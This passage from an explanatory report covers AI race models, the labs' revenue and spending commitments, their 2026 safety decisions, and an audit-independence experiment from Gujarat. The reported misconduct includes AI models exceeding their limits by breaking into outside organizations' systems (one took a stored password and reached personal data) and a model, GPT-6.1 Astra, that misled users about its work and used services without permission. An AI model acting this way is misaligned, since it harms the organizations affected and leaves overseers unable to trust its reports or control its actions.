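When safety research takes 25 percent of compute and capability research takes 75 percent, none is left to serve customers. A lab that depends on sales couldn't do this. The labs in the model can, because Gan counts only their value at the end of the race, not what they earn from customers before then.

The racing model therefore can't measure the effect of revenue directly. Adding revenue could change the result in either direction. Labs would have to reserve some chips for customers, which would slow capability research. But a better AI model would immediately increase sales, which would give labs another reason to hurry.

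The numbers are also judgments about a scenario, not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, then set κ to match that example. The speed of the race is therefore an input to the model, and the 69 months is a result.

No value of κ produces such a race if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. The researchers weren't asked about a takeoff at full speed, which ought to be more dangerous than the average future. Still, many of them may put the chance of catastrophe at full speed below 11.8 percent, and this version of the model wouldn't apply if they're right.

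Both of Gan's models also assume that the danger ends when the takeoff period does. When Gan drops this assumption in the allocation model, one of the fixed rules leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe.

A little evidence suggests that real people behave like the labs in these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants often chose the fast, unsafe option, even in the version where their own risk could reach 90 percent. People playing a short game have far less to lose than a company does, so the result is weak evidence of the effect's size in the industry.

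### Races with resources and profits

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, come closer to the question of revenue by asking what happens when each firm has more resources. In their model, firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of disaster depends on how many firms compete.

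When there are few firms, each expects to gain if any of them succeeds, and extra resources can make the result safer. Above a critical number, the expected value of success is negative and extra resources raise the risk, but the firms still race. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

If that is right, the same revenue could make an industry safer when it has few competitors and more dangerous when it has many. Nobody knows whether today's AI industry is concentrated enough for the revenue to make it safer.

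In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race between two firms that earn profits throughout. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. A disaster ends both firms' profits. Capability can advance at a speed of up to 1, while safety advances at a fixed speed g. There is no danger as long as neither firm's capability exceeds the level that safety has reached. Each firm can advance at full speed or limit itself to the speed of safety.

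The outcome depends on the hazard of racing ahead:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they can't sustain a safe pace.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may settle into either a race or a safe pace.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, they can sustain a safe pace, and a permanent race is no longer stable.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off at the safe pace. But if one firm expects the other to race regardless, it will race too, because it would only lose its lead by slowing down alone.

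This model gives reason to doubt that a richer company will be more careful because it has more to lose. Doubling both firms' profits at every level of capability would leave the limits unchanged, since it would double the gains from racing as well as the losses from a disaster. The limits depend on the percentage by which a more capable model raises a firm's profit. The larger that percentage, the greater the danger needed to stop a race.

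In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety advances on its own, and firms can't buy more of it. If research paid for by sales could raise g, both limits would fall and a safe pace would be easier to sustain. In Gan's model, labs instead race faster when safety research becomes more productive, which offsets 26 to 34 percent of the gain. The results differ because of what a careful firm can earn. A firm that keeps pace with safety in Fudenberg and Koh's model still improves its product, and faster safety progress lets it improve sooner. Better safety research doesn't reduce the reward for arriving first in Gan's model.

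AI executives have described their own position in similar terms. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and shows why firms need to see what their rivals are doing. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop only if the other stops. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes, even though both would rather have stopped together. AI companies usually have stronger models in their laboratories than on sale, so a rival's products are a poor guide to how advanced its models are.

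### Bills that fall due whatever the demand

Anthropic's prospectus shows how the pressure to keep improving its models leads to large spending commitments. Within the computing deals tallied at up to $807 billion, The Indian Express puts the minimum payments at $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic must pay most of this $269 billion regardless of how much capacity it uses. But either side can cancel the SpaceXAI agreements, worth up to $120.5 billion, with 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in early 2027.

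Revenue is much less certain. About 80 percent of it in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay based on how much they use Claude. Some large customers have promised to spend a minimum amount, but others can leave whenever a better model appears. The company acknowledges that it needs to release increasingly capable models to attract customers and increase revenue.

The company's cloud agreements look manageable as long as sales keep growing. Mowshowitz gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $67 billion a year. The agreements total roughly $450 billion and, spread evenly over seven to ten years, would cost $45 billion to $64 billion a year. That is 67 to 96 percent of revenue at the third-quarter rate, while all computing took 55 percent in the first half of the year. Revenue would have to grow by 22 to 74 percent to bring the share back to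 55 percent. It grew by 45 percent in the third quarter alone.

Anthropic could also cover a shortfall from its reserves, about $131 billion at the end of June 2026, so it could afford to delay a model by some months. A pause of several years would be harder to fund, because the bills would continue while customers moved to rivals, and investors would have to pay for contracts that they had expected sales to cover.

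The contracts could help safety research if demand fell, because Anthropic would still be paying for chips that no customer wanted and could use them for that research at almost no extra cost. But managers would also be tempted to train a stronger model on them and win customers back.

Anthropic's plans for growth depend on AI that helps build its successors. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the core business plan is "closing the loop", and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. In Gan's models, this loop makes capability research ten times as fast by the end. Revenue pays for a better model, which attracts more revenue and speeds up the next round of research.

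Safety research gets no such boost in Gan's baseline. That may be too pessimistic, since AI agents already do some of Anthropic's safety research. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as showing that the company will not slow down on its own and wants any limit to apply to the whole industry.

### Whether leaving the race would help

Anthropic can reply that a lab that stops competing loses access to the models most worth studying, along with its influence over other developers. The point about access challenges Gan's baseline, which assumes that a month of safety research is worth as much on a weak model as on a strong one, and that the knowledge keeps its full value later. The baseline leaves out Anthropic's argument that the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level.

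Gan also considers the case where safety research becomes more productive as models improve. The advice to do most of the research early still holds unless productivity rises more than about threefold during the takeoff period. The rise could be larger if the worst problems appear late, in which case a lab without strong models would miss the most useful months of research.

There is also some evidence of influence. In September 2026 Amodei publicly called on the industry to slow the development of capabilities so that safety research could catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the leaders of other American AI companies, including Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, soon voiced their support. The director of a small research institute would probably not have received the same response. However, Gan points out that the safety accord six companies signed at the White House later that month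 does not limit the speed of development.

In Gan's race, rivals slow down when one lab does, rather than filling the gap as the reply also assumes. If one of the three labs cuts capability research to 0.06 percent of its compute, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This 18-point reduction is large, though it is only 27 percent of what a common limit at the same level would achieve. About 14 of the 18 points come from removing most of the danger that the restrained lab itself created.

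The 18-point estimate is probably too optimistic. Each lab in the model has its own fixed supply of chips, so when one lab slows down, the others can't use its chips. If Anthropic withdrew, Google and Amazon could sell the computing capacity to someone else, and Anthropic's customers and many of its researchers would probably go to competitors.

The same model can be used to estimate roughly what a safety-minded lab must achieve to justify joining the race. With two racing labs, the risk of catastrophe is 53 percent. A third lab that races like the others raises it by 22 points, to 75 percent. Suppose the third lab might use its influence to bring about the common rule that lowers the risk to 6 percent, and that no common rule would be agreed without it. The lab would need about a one in three chance of success to make up for the risk it adds. If the best rule it could hope for allowed a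 delay of only a year, which leaves the risk at 47 percent, it would need almost a four in five chance.

But if another company would have taken the third place anyway, as Anthropic assumes, then Anthropic's presence adds no risk. Even a small chance of bringing about a common limit would then justify earning the revenue that keeps it in the race.

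## What AI companies did when caution cost them money

In models of an AI race, a lab that slows down alone mostly loses ground to its rivals, so it keeps going. Anthropic and OpenAI have faced real decisions like this, where caution seemed likely to cost them income. They chose caution in some cases but not in others.

Delaying a product costs a company profit, but it can also benefit the company through fewer accidents, lighter regulation and a better reputation. A company that cares only about profit will delay whenever those benefits are worth more than the lost profit, so a delay is evidence of another motive only when it costs more than it brings in. Outsiders rarely know either amount, but they can still look at what the company gave up, for how long, and what else was going on at the time.

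Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission (Amodei, 2026).

### Models held back from customers

The earliest example dates from the summer of 2022, when Anthropic had about 50 employees and had just trained the first Claude. Amodei kept testing the model instead of releasing it, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT some three months later. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the decision to wait probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. No public accident or government threat had forced that decision, and the company was far from rich. But nobody yet knew how popular chatbots would become, so the gain Amodei gave up was much less certain than it now appears. The race began anyway, and Amodei later said that the decision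 was probably right but "not totally clear-cut".

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company considered it too dangerous to release to the public. It gave access only to selected organizations, which could use the model to repair their own systems. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay on Anthropic's share sale, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

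Anthropic has not said how much the delay cost. Its revenue averaged about $2.7 billion a month in the first half of 2026, so if a general release of Mythos would have raised that by a tenth for four months, the company gave up about $1.1 billion. The true figure could be much lower, because Anthropic didn't have enough chips to meet demand. Chips that weren't running Mythos could run other Claude models for paying customers, so the company would have lost only the difference in revenue.

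Anthropic also had selfish reasons to wait. If criminals had used Mythos to break into hospitals or banks, the company would have faced lawsuits and perhaps a ban. The restricted launch was also good advertising, because it showed large companies that Anthropic had a model it considered too powerful to sell freely. If its lead was really several months, few customers could have found an equally good model elsewhere. The precaution was also imperfect, since an unauthorized group gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches.

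OpenAI made a similar decision on September 28, 2026, when it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model* reports that the model sometimes misled users about its work and used outside services without asking, even when this could be risky. The model also wrote better than its predecessor and was less likely to give up on hard tasks, so OpenAI was withholding improvements that customers would have liked.

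The decision is consistent with the promise OpenAI made after its flattering GPT-4o update, that deception could block a launch.

OpenAI lost some publicity, since it announced the decision a day before its annual developers' conference. However, Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* notes that the company had launched three other GPT-6 models that month and expected to release more soon. OpenAI also hoped to reuse the cancelled model's base, which would save much of what it had spent on training. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November, so customers waited roughly two to six weeks longer than planned for an upgrade. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Astra second among all models.

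OpenAI was under considerable pressure when it scrapped Astra 6.1. Its agents had broken into other organizations' computers, Florida's attorney general was suing it, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. Releasing a model with a known tendency to exceed its instructions would have been bad for business as well as dangerous. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the choice but argues that no private company should be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product.

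### The dispute with the Pentagon

In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the government pressed the company to be less cautious. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. In February 2026, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei to roll back the company's safeguards or risk losing a $200 million contract.

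Anthropic kept its limits, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. The contract was worth only about 2 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of 2025. The designation could cost Anthropic more, because it could also drive away companies that sell to the military. Rivals did not show the same restraint, and OpenAI soon made its own deal with the Pentagon.

The courts divided, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear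 the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

This is probably the best evidence that Anthropic will accept a loss on principle. The government demanded less caution and made the penalty for refusing explicit, and the company did not give way even after it was penalized. Reputation may still have played a part, since many of its employees and customers would have disliked a retreat. The losses also turned out to be bearable. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion by the end of July 2026, though the company could not have been sure of that growth in February.

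The dispute was about how a customer may use a finished model. A company can turn away a customer over that and still develop stronger models as fast as it can.

### A weaker promise to pause

Anthropic loosened one of its own safety rules in the same month that it defied the Pentagon. In September 2023, it had published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety requirements that become stricter as its models grow more capable. Under that version, the company would pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, whatever its competitors did.

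The third version, from February 2026, removed this unconditional rule. Anthropic now promised to delay development only if its leaders thought both that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In a statement quoted by Enterprise AI World, the company said the new version separates its recommendations for the whole industry from "what we can achieve as an individual company".

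Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave competition as the reason. Futurism quotes him as saying that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that one company's promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Amodei also spoke that month about the commercial pressure on Anthropic.

The labs in the racing models reason the same way. Kaplan may be right, but Anthropic knew about this problem when it made the original promise. Futurism argues that the change contradicts Anthropic's reason for existing. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw it as a sign that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode", because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with what the models could do.

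Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that Anthropic now has "no commitments, only statements of intent". Mowshowitz prefers this to pretending that the old system worked, but regrets that outsiders have lost the assurance that comes from a company taking broken promises seriously. Supporters of the early policies had also hoped that lawmakers would turn widely adopted voluntary rules into legal minimums, which is harder once companies start to withdraw those rules.

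Competition explains the revision better than Hegseth's ultimatum does, although the timing suggests that the ultimatum might have caused it. The Pentagon wanted freedom to use Claude, and its demand did not require Anthropic to change its rules on training. The revision cost the company no income, and it removed a rule that might later have halted the training of its next product.

### Pauses after the summer's break-ins

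AI companies were tested again in July 2026, when OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic followed on July 30, disclosing after a review of 141,000 test runs that Claude had entered three organizations' systems. Meta and Google later reported similar break-ins by their own models.

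Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic then paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks and was the second leading lab to disclose such a pause, after OpenAI. Anthropic described a narrower measure to Axios, saying it had paused "some training environments" while it installed real-time monitoring and strengthened the sealed-off systems in which it tests models (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

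The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and the product teams stopped developing new features. The engineers made up nearly 3 percent of its workforce, which was about 5,300 at the end of September. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before it could leave this work. The change came just as a rival was catching up, and customers would eventually notice the missing features.

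But a profit-seeking company would probably have done much the same. Anthropic's models had entered strangers' computers in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. In one case, a model found a stored password, gained administrator access and reached an individual's personal data. A second round of break-ins would have exposed the company to lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of business customers who had to trust Claude with their systems. OpenAI had paused as well, so Anthropic was less likely to fall behind by pausing.

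### Before the share sale

Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei wrote that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom, and that the company had tried to put "prudence over profit".

Commentators disagreed about how the essay would affect the sale. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* said the banks handling the sale might lower their target price or postpone it. One of Anthropic's investors replied that the market "knows how to price risk". Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers dismissed the essay as marketing for the sale, though he chooses to take Amodei's worries at face value.

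Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, because concerns about safety made this "an ill-advised moment to go public". OpenAI had already indicated that it was unlikely to be ready before 2027, so the decision may have been a smaller sacrifice than it appears.

Anthropic was meanwhile considering a release that would help it commercially. Three people told Reuters that it was weighing whether to launch a new model to counter GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on September 3. The Standard describes why investors were nervous:

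- Astra accounted for about 13 percent of the business spending on AI tracked by Ramp, an expense-management company, against about 8 percent for Claude Fable.
- On OpenRouter, a service that connects software developers to many different models, customers had spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years.
- Meta, one of Anthropic's largest customers, was looking to use Claude less.

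One of the three people said that the company was evaluating the model's safety before deciding. Anthropic declined to comment.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, ten days after Amodei's essay. The Reuters report doesn't name the model under discussion, so it may or may not be Opus 5.5. The company could also have planned the date long before Astra appeared. Still, the release was useful, because Anthropic's growth had slowed in the third quarter and Mowshowitz expected Opus 5.5 to bring an impressive fourth quarter. Anthropic released updated versions of its Fable and Mythos models on November 9, ten days before the shares began trading.

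None of this strictly contradicts the essay, in which Amodei asked companies to improve models more slowly. Selling an existing model doesn't violate that request, especially if the model has passed its safety tests. But the release brings in money for the next model and pressures rivals to respond. Amodei acknowledges this problem in his second essay, where he argues that a leading company can do more to move others towards better safety practices, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

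Anthropic disclosed in the risk factors of its share prospectus, filed on October 26, that it had delayed the first stage of training for a new frontier model by more than a month to improve protection against theft. It warned investors that such pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

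### The delay of November 30

The shares began trading on November 19, and eleven days later Amodei published his second essay. He announced that Anthropic would start training its next frontier model in January instead of November. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety. He said no particular incident had prompted it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as saying the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

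Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes the other measures. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. These 100 are only about 2 percent of its workforce, but nearly as many as the 119 safety staff that outside researchers had been able to find there. The company also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and reported fixing more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

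Some of this work protects the company's own property. A thief who copied the numbers that make up a trained model could run it without paying Anthropic, so even an owner with no interest in public safety would want strong security. The alignment work has less immediate commercial value.

Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so each lost week meant more lost progress. But Anthropic stopped only the first stage of training. It could still improve its existing models, and it kept selling them.

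Anthropic also paused the general release of some new models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays". According to Tech Trenches, the pause lasts until the company has better filters against misuse. Outsiders can't estimate the lost sales without knowing which models Anthropic held back or when it would otherwise have released them.

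A third measure was a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a newly trained frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. The wait probably slows capability research only a little. Suppose the company completes a new frontier model every 48 days, the gap between its September and November releases, and each makes that research 10 percent faster than the one before. Waiting 14 days out of every 48 would then slow it by about 3 percent.

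Amodei also wants the law to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days. If new models kept arriving every 48 days, a lab under that rule could never use its latest model to build the next one. This would be a much larger sacrifice, but Anthropic would make it only if its competitors had to as well.

### Doubts about the delay

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay. No outsider saw the original November date, and the company alone decides when it has done enough to begin. The essay concedes that a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk, so some delay probably did occur.

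A second objection in the same essay is that the delay was old news, because the prospectus had already mentioned it. The prospectus and the November essay do seem to describe the same delay. The prospectus gave protection against theft as the reason, and the November essay added alignment, so Anthropic may have extended the delay or given it a second purpose. Either way, people who bought shares in the offering had been warned. That counts against the suspicion that the company hid its caution until it had their money, but it also means the announcement involved less new sacrifice than the headlines suggested.

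Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently did not punish the company. But the rise is poor evidence that they value caution, because they already knew about a delay. The index provider MSCI was also adding the shares to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced many funds to buy them.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz only partly accepts Amodei's claim that Anthropic has repeatedly put its mission before revenue. He says Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice, in ways outsiders may not notice.

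### Other explanations for the restraint

| Decision | What the company gave up | How long | What rivals were doing | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back the first Claude, 2022 | A chance to launch before ChatGPT | Several months | OpenAI launched | Demand for chatbots still unknown |
| Anthropic keeps its limits on military use, February 2026 | A $200 million contract, and perhaps other customers | Still continuing | OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon | Support from staff and customers |
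| Anthropic drops its unconditional promise to pause, February 2026 | Nothing; it kept the freedom to train | Still in force | Developing new models quickly | Belief that stopping alone would not help |
| Anthropic limits access to Mythos, February to June 2026 | Sales and part of its lead | About four months | Several months behind, by Amodei's account | Legal risk, publicity, shortage of chips |
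| Anthropic pauses some training and product work, summer 2026 | New features and several weeks of some training | Several weeks | OpenAI also paused | Its own models' break-ins |
| Anthropic weighs a release to counter OpenAI, September 2026 | Nothing, if it went ahead | Opus 5.5 came out within days | OpenAI was gaining customers | Release already planned; safety tests passed |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | An October launch | About two to six weeks | Anthropic had just released Opus 5.5 | Break-ins, a lawsuit, a Senate hearing |
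| Anthropic delays training and some releases, November 2026 | Part of its lead and some sales | At least six weeks | OpenAI had just released GPT-6.2 Astra | Reputation, protection against theft |

Public incidents explain the summer pauses and OpenAI's September decision well. They may also have influenced the November delay, though Amodei said no single incident prompted it. They can't explain the Pentagon dispute or the restrictions on Mythos, which began before the break-ins became public.

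Government pressure encouraged caution in some ways and discouraged it in others. Lawsuits and hearings gave companies a reason to be careful, and at the end of September several of them signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House. But President Trump had rejected a slowdown and called fears that AI might endanger humanity a "hoax". A company that wanted only to please the administration had little reason to postpone a training run and would have dropped its limits on military use.

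Large reserves made caution easier to afford, much as spare cash seems to have helped airlines and factories prevent accidents. Anthropic could easily pay its bills through a six-week delay. But money can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic was cautious in 2022, when it had very little, and withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, when it had plenty.

Restraint by competitors probably mattered in the summer, when Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training, but it is a less convincing explanation for November. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay on the same day as Amodei's, saying they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. But Tech Trenches points out that they set no threshold or date, and OpenAI had released a new flagship model only two weeks earlier.

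Reputation is the hardest explanation to rule out, because Anthropic's own strategy depends on it. Amodei writes that many recruits choose the company for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the employers they turned down, who then become more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers. If he is right, caution helps Anthropic attract talent and make sales, which offsets part of what it gives up. That makes safety more affordable, but it also makes the company's motives harder to judge. It also suggests that Anthropic will be most cautious where people can see it.

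### What a few announced decisions can establish

These cases can settle little, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company that puts safety first chooses caution in 80 percent of such decisions, while a company that mainly wants to look careful does so in 50 percent. Each cautious choice then multiplies the odds that Anthropic is the first kind of company by 1.6 (80 divided by 50), and each incautious one multiplies them by 0.4 (20 divided by 50).

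The table contains five cautious choices by Anthropic and two that point the other way. If the cases are independent, together they multiply the odds by about 1.7. Someone who began with even odds would end at about 63 percent. The result depends heavily on how one counts:

| How one counts Anthropic's decisions | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|
| Five cautious, two incautious | × 1.7 |
| The September release does not count as incautious | × 4.2 |
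| The summer pauses and the November delay count as one decision | × 1.05 |
| Two more incautious decisions never became public | × 0.27 |

The last row matters most, because the companies announced nearly all the cautious decisions themselves. Reuters learned of the September deliberations from anonymous sources. A manager who overrules a safety team and releases a model on schedule has no reason to publicize the decision, and if nothing goes wrong, outsiders may never hear of it.

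The simplest version of the objection from dependence, that a company that lives on sales never gives any up, is wrong. Anthropic refused a government customer at a known financial cost, and both companies withheld products that they could have sold. But Anthropic's written promises do not bind it, since it removed the most demanding one when competition made it inconvenient. Nine months later it delayed a training run, even though the revised policy gave it more freedom to continue. Its promises have so far been a poor guide to its behaviour, which has been sometimes less cautious and sometimes more cautious than they suggested.

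No case yet shows what either company would do if caution threatened its position. The longest delay of a finished model in 2026 was about four months, and it came when Anthropic believed it was well ahead. In mid-November its Claude Fable 5.2 still ranked first in Artificial Analysis' tests. A company that delayed for a year while its rivals kept releasing models could lose most of its customers.

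## Evaluators and auditors paid by the company they check

Most of what outsiders know about AI companies' caution comes from the companies themselves. Independent evaluators and auditors could supply better evidence, but someone has to pay them, and the company they check usually has the most money. That company also has the most to gain from a favorable report.

An inspector paid by the company being inspected may do better by finding no problems. A bad report can bring the company fines and delays, and the company can hire a more lenient inspector next year. A bigger inspection budget doesn't solve this, since it also increases the income that an honest inspector could lose. Paying for repairs doesn't create the same conflict, because the company wants a leaking valve fixed and the engineer does well by fixing it.

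Credit ratings give some evidence of the problem. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the first agency had more business at stake. The paper also reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when an auditor's income stops depending on the client.

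### How plants in Gujarat hired their auditors

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly pollution audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant chose and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent their report to the plant and the state regulator.

The regulator considered the audit reports too unreliable to use and gave them only a cursory review, even though the rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. A firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate, and a plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

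Plants under this system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors apparently did not take all the measurements they reported.

The threat of losing a certificate might not keep auditors honest, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an auditor has 15 clients, each worth $300 in future profit, so its certificate is worth $4,500. If an honest bad report has a 50 percent chance of losing that one client, honesty costs $150 on average, and a 4 percent chance of losing the certificate is enough to deter a false report. But if a reputation for strictness would drive away half of its clients, honesty costs $2,250, and the chance of losing the certificate would have to exceed 50 percent.

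### What the experiment changed

Working with the regulator, the economists studied all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly chose 233 for a new system in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
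- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random fifth of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

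Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system. Those plants' auditors did not know this might happen, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual emissions.

### Fewer false reports and less pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the rechecks found that 59 percent exceeded it. About 73 percent of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the rechecks. A reading in that range shows compliance without being suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

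The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. For particles in smoke, 39 percent of the auditors' readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the rechecks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system than under the old one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

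About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the overall estimate fell to 0.11 and was only borderline statistically significant. They think the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had records of breaking the rules.

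The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. This fits the regulator's habit of punishing mainly extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent of cases where readings were less than 50 percent over. Honest reports seem to have reduced pollution mainly where plants expected the regulator to act on them.

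Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. The cost estimate leaves out some of what plants spent on reducing pollution, and the benefit depends on uncertain estimates of the harm pollution does.

### Which parts of the new system mattered

The experiment tested random assignment, central payment, rechecks and accuracy bonuses as a package, so it can't isolate the effect of each. There is some evidence about the bonuses alone, though it is weaker, because they began a year after the other parts. When the bonuses started, reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar jump elsewhere. Something else could have changed at the same time, but the timing suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own.

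Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors could pocket higher pay if nobody checked their work. Rechecks would be less effective if plants still chose their auditors, since a reputation for leniency would bring in business. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee were too low to pay for measurements.

In the invented example, random assignment means honesty no longer costs the auditor $2,250, so even a small chance of losing the certificate would deter a false report. Rechecks make that chance much larger. If each plant has a one in five chance of a recheck, an auditor who invents readings at ten plants has an 89 percent chance of being rechecked at least once.

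The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the experiment did not test a pool that polluters paid for. Such a pool would probably work just as well if every plant paid the same charge whatever its auditor found, because an auditor would gain nothing by pleasing a particular plant. Auditing all 473 plants at 45,000 rupees each would cost about $426,000 a year.

### Anthropic's evaluators

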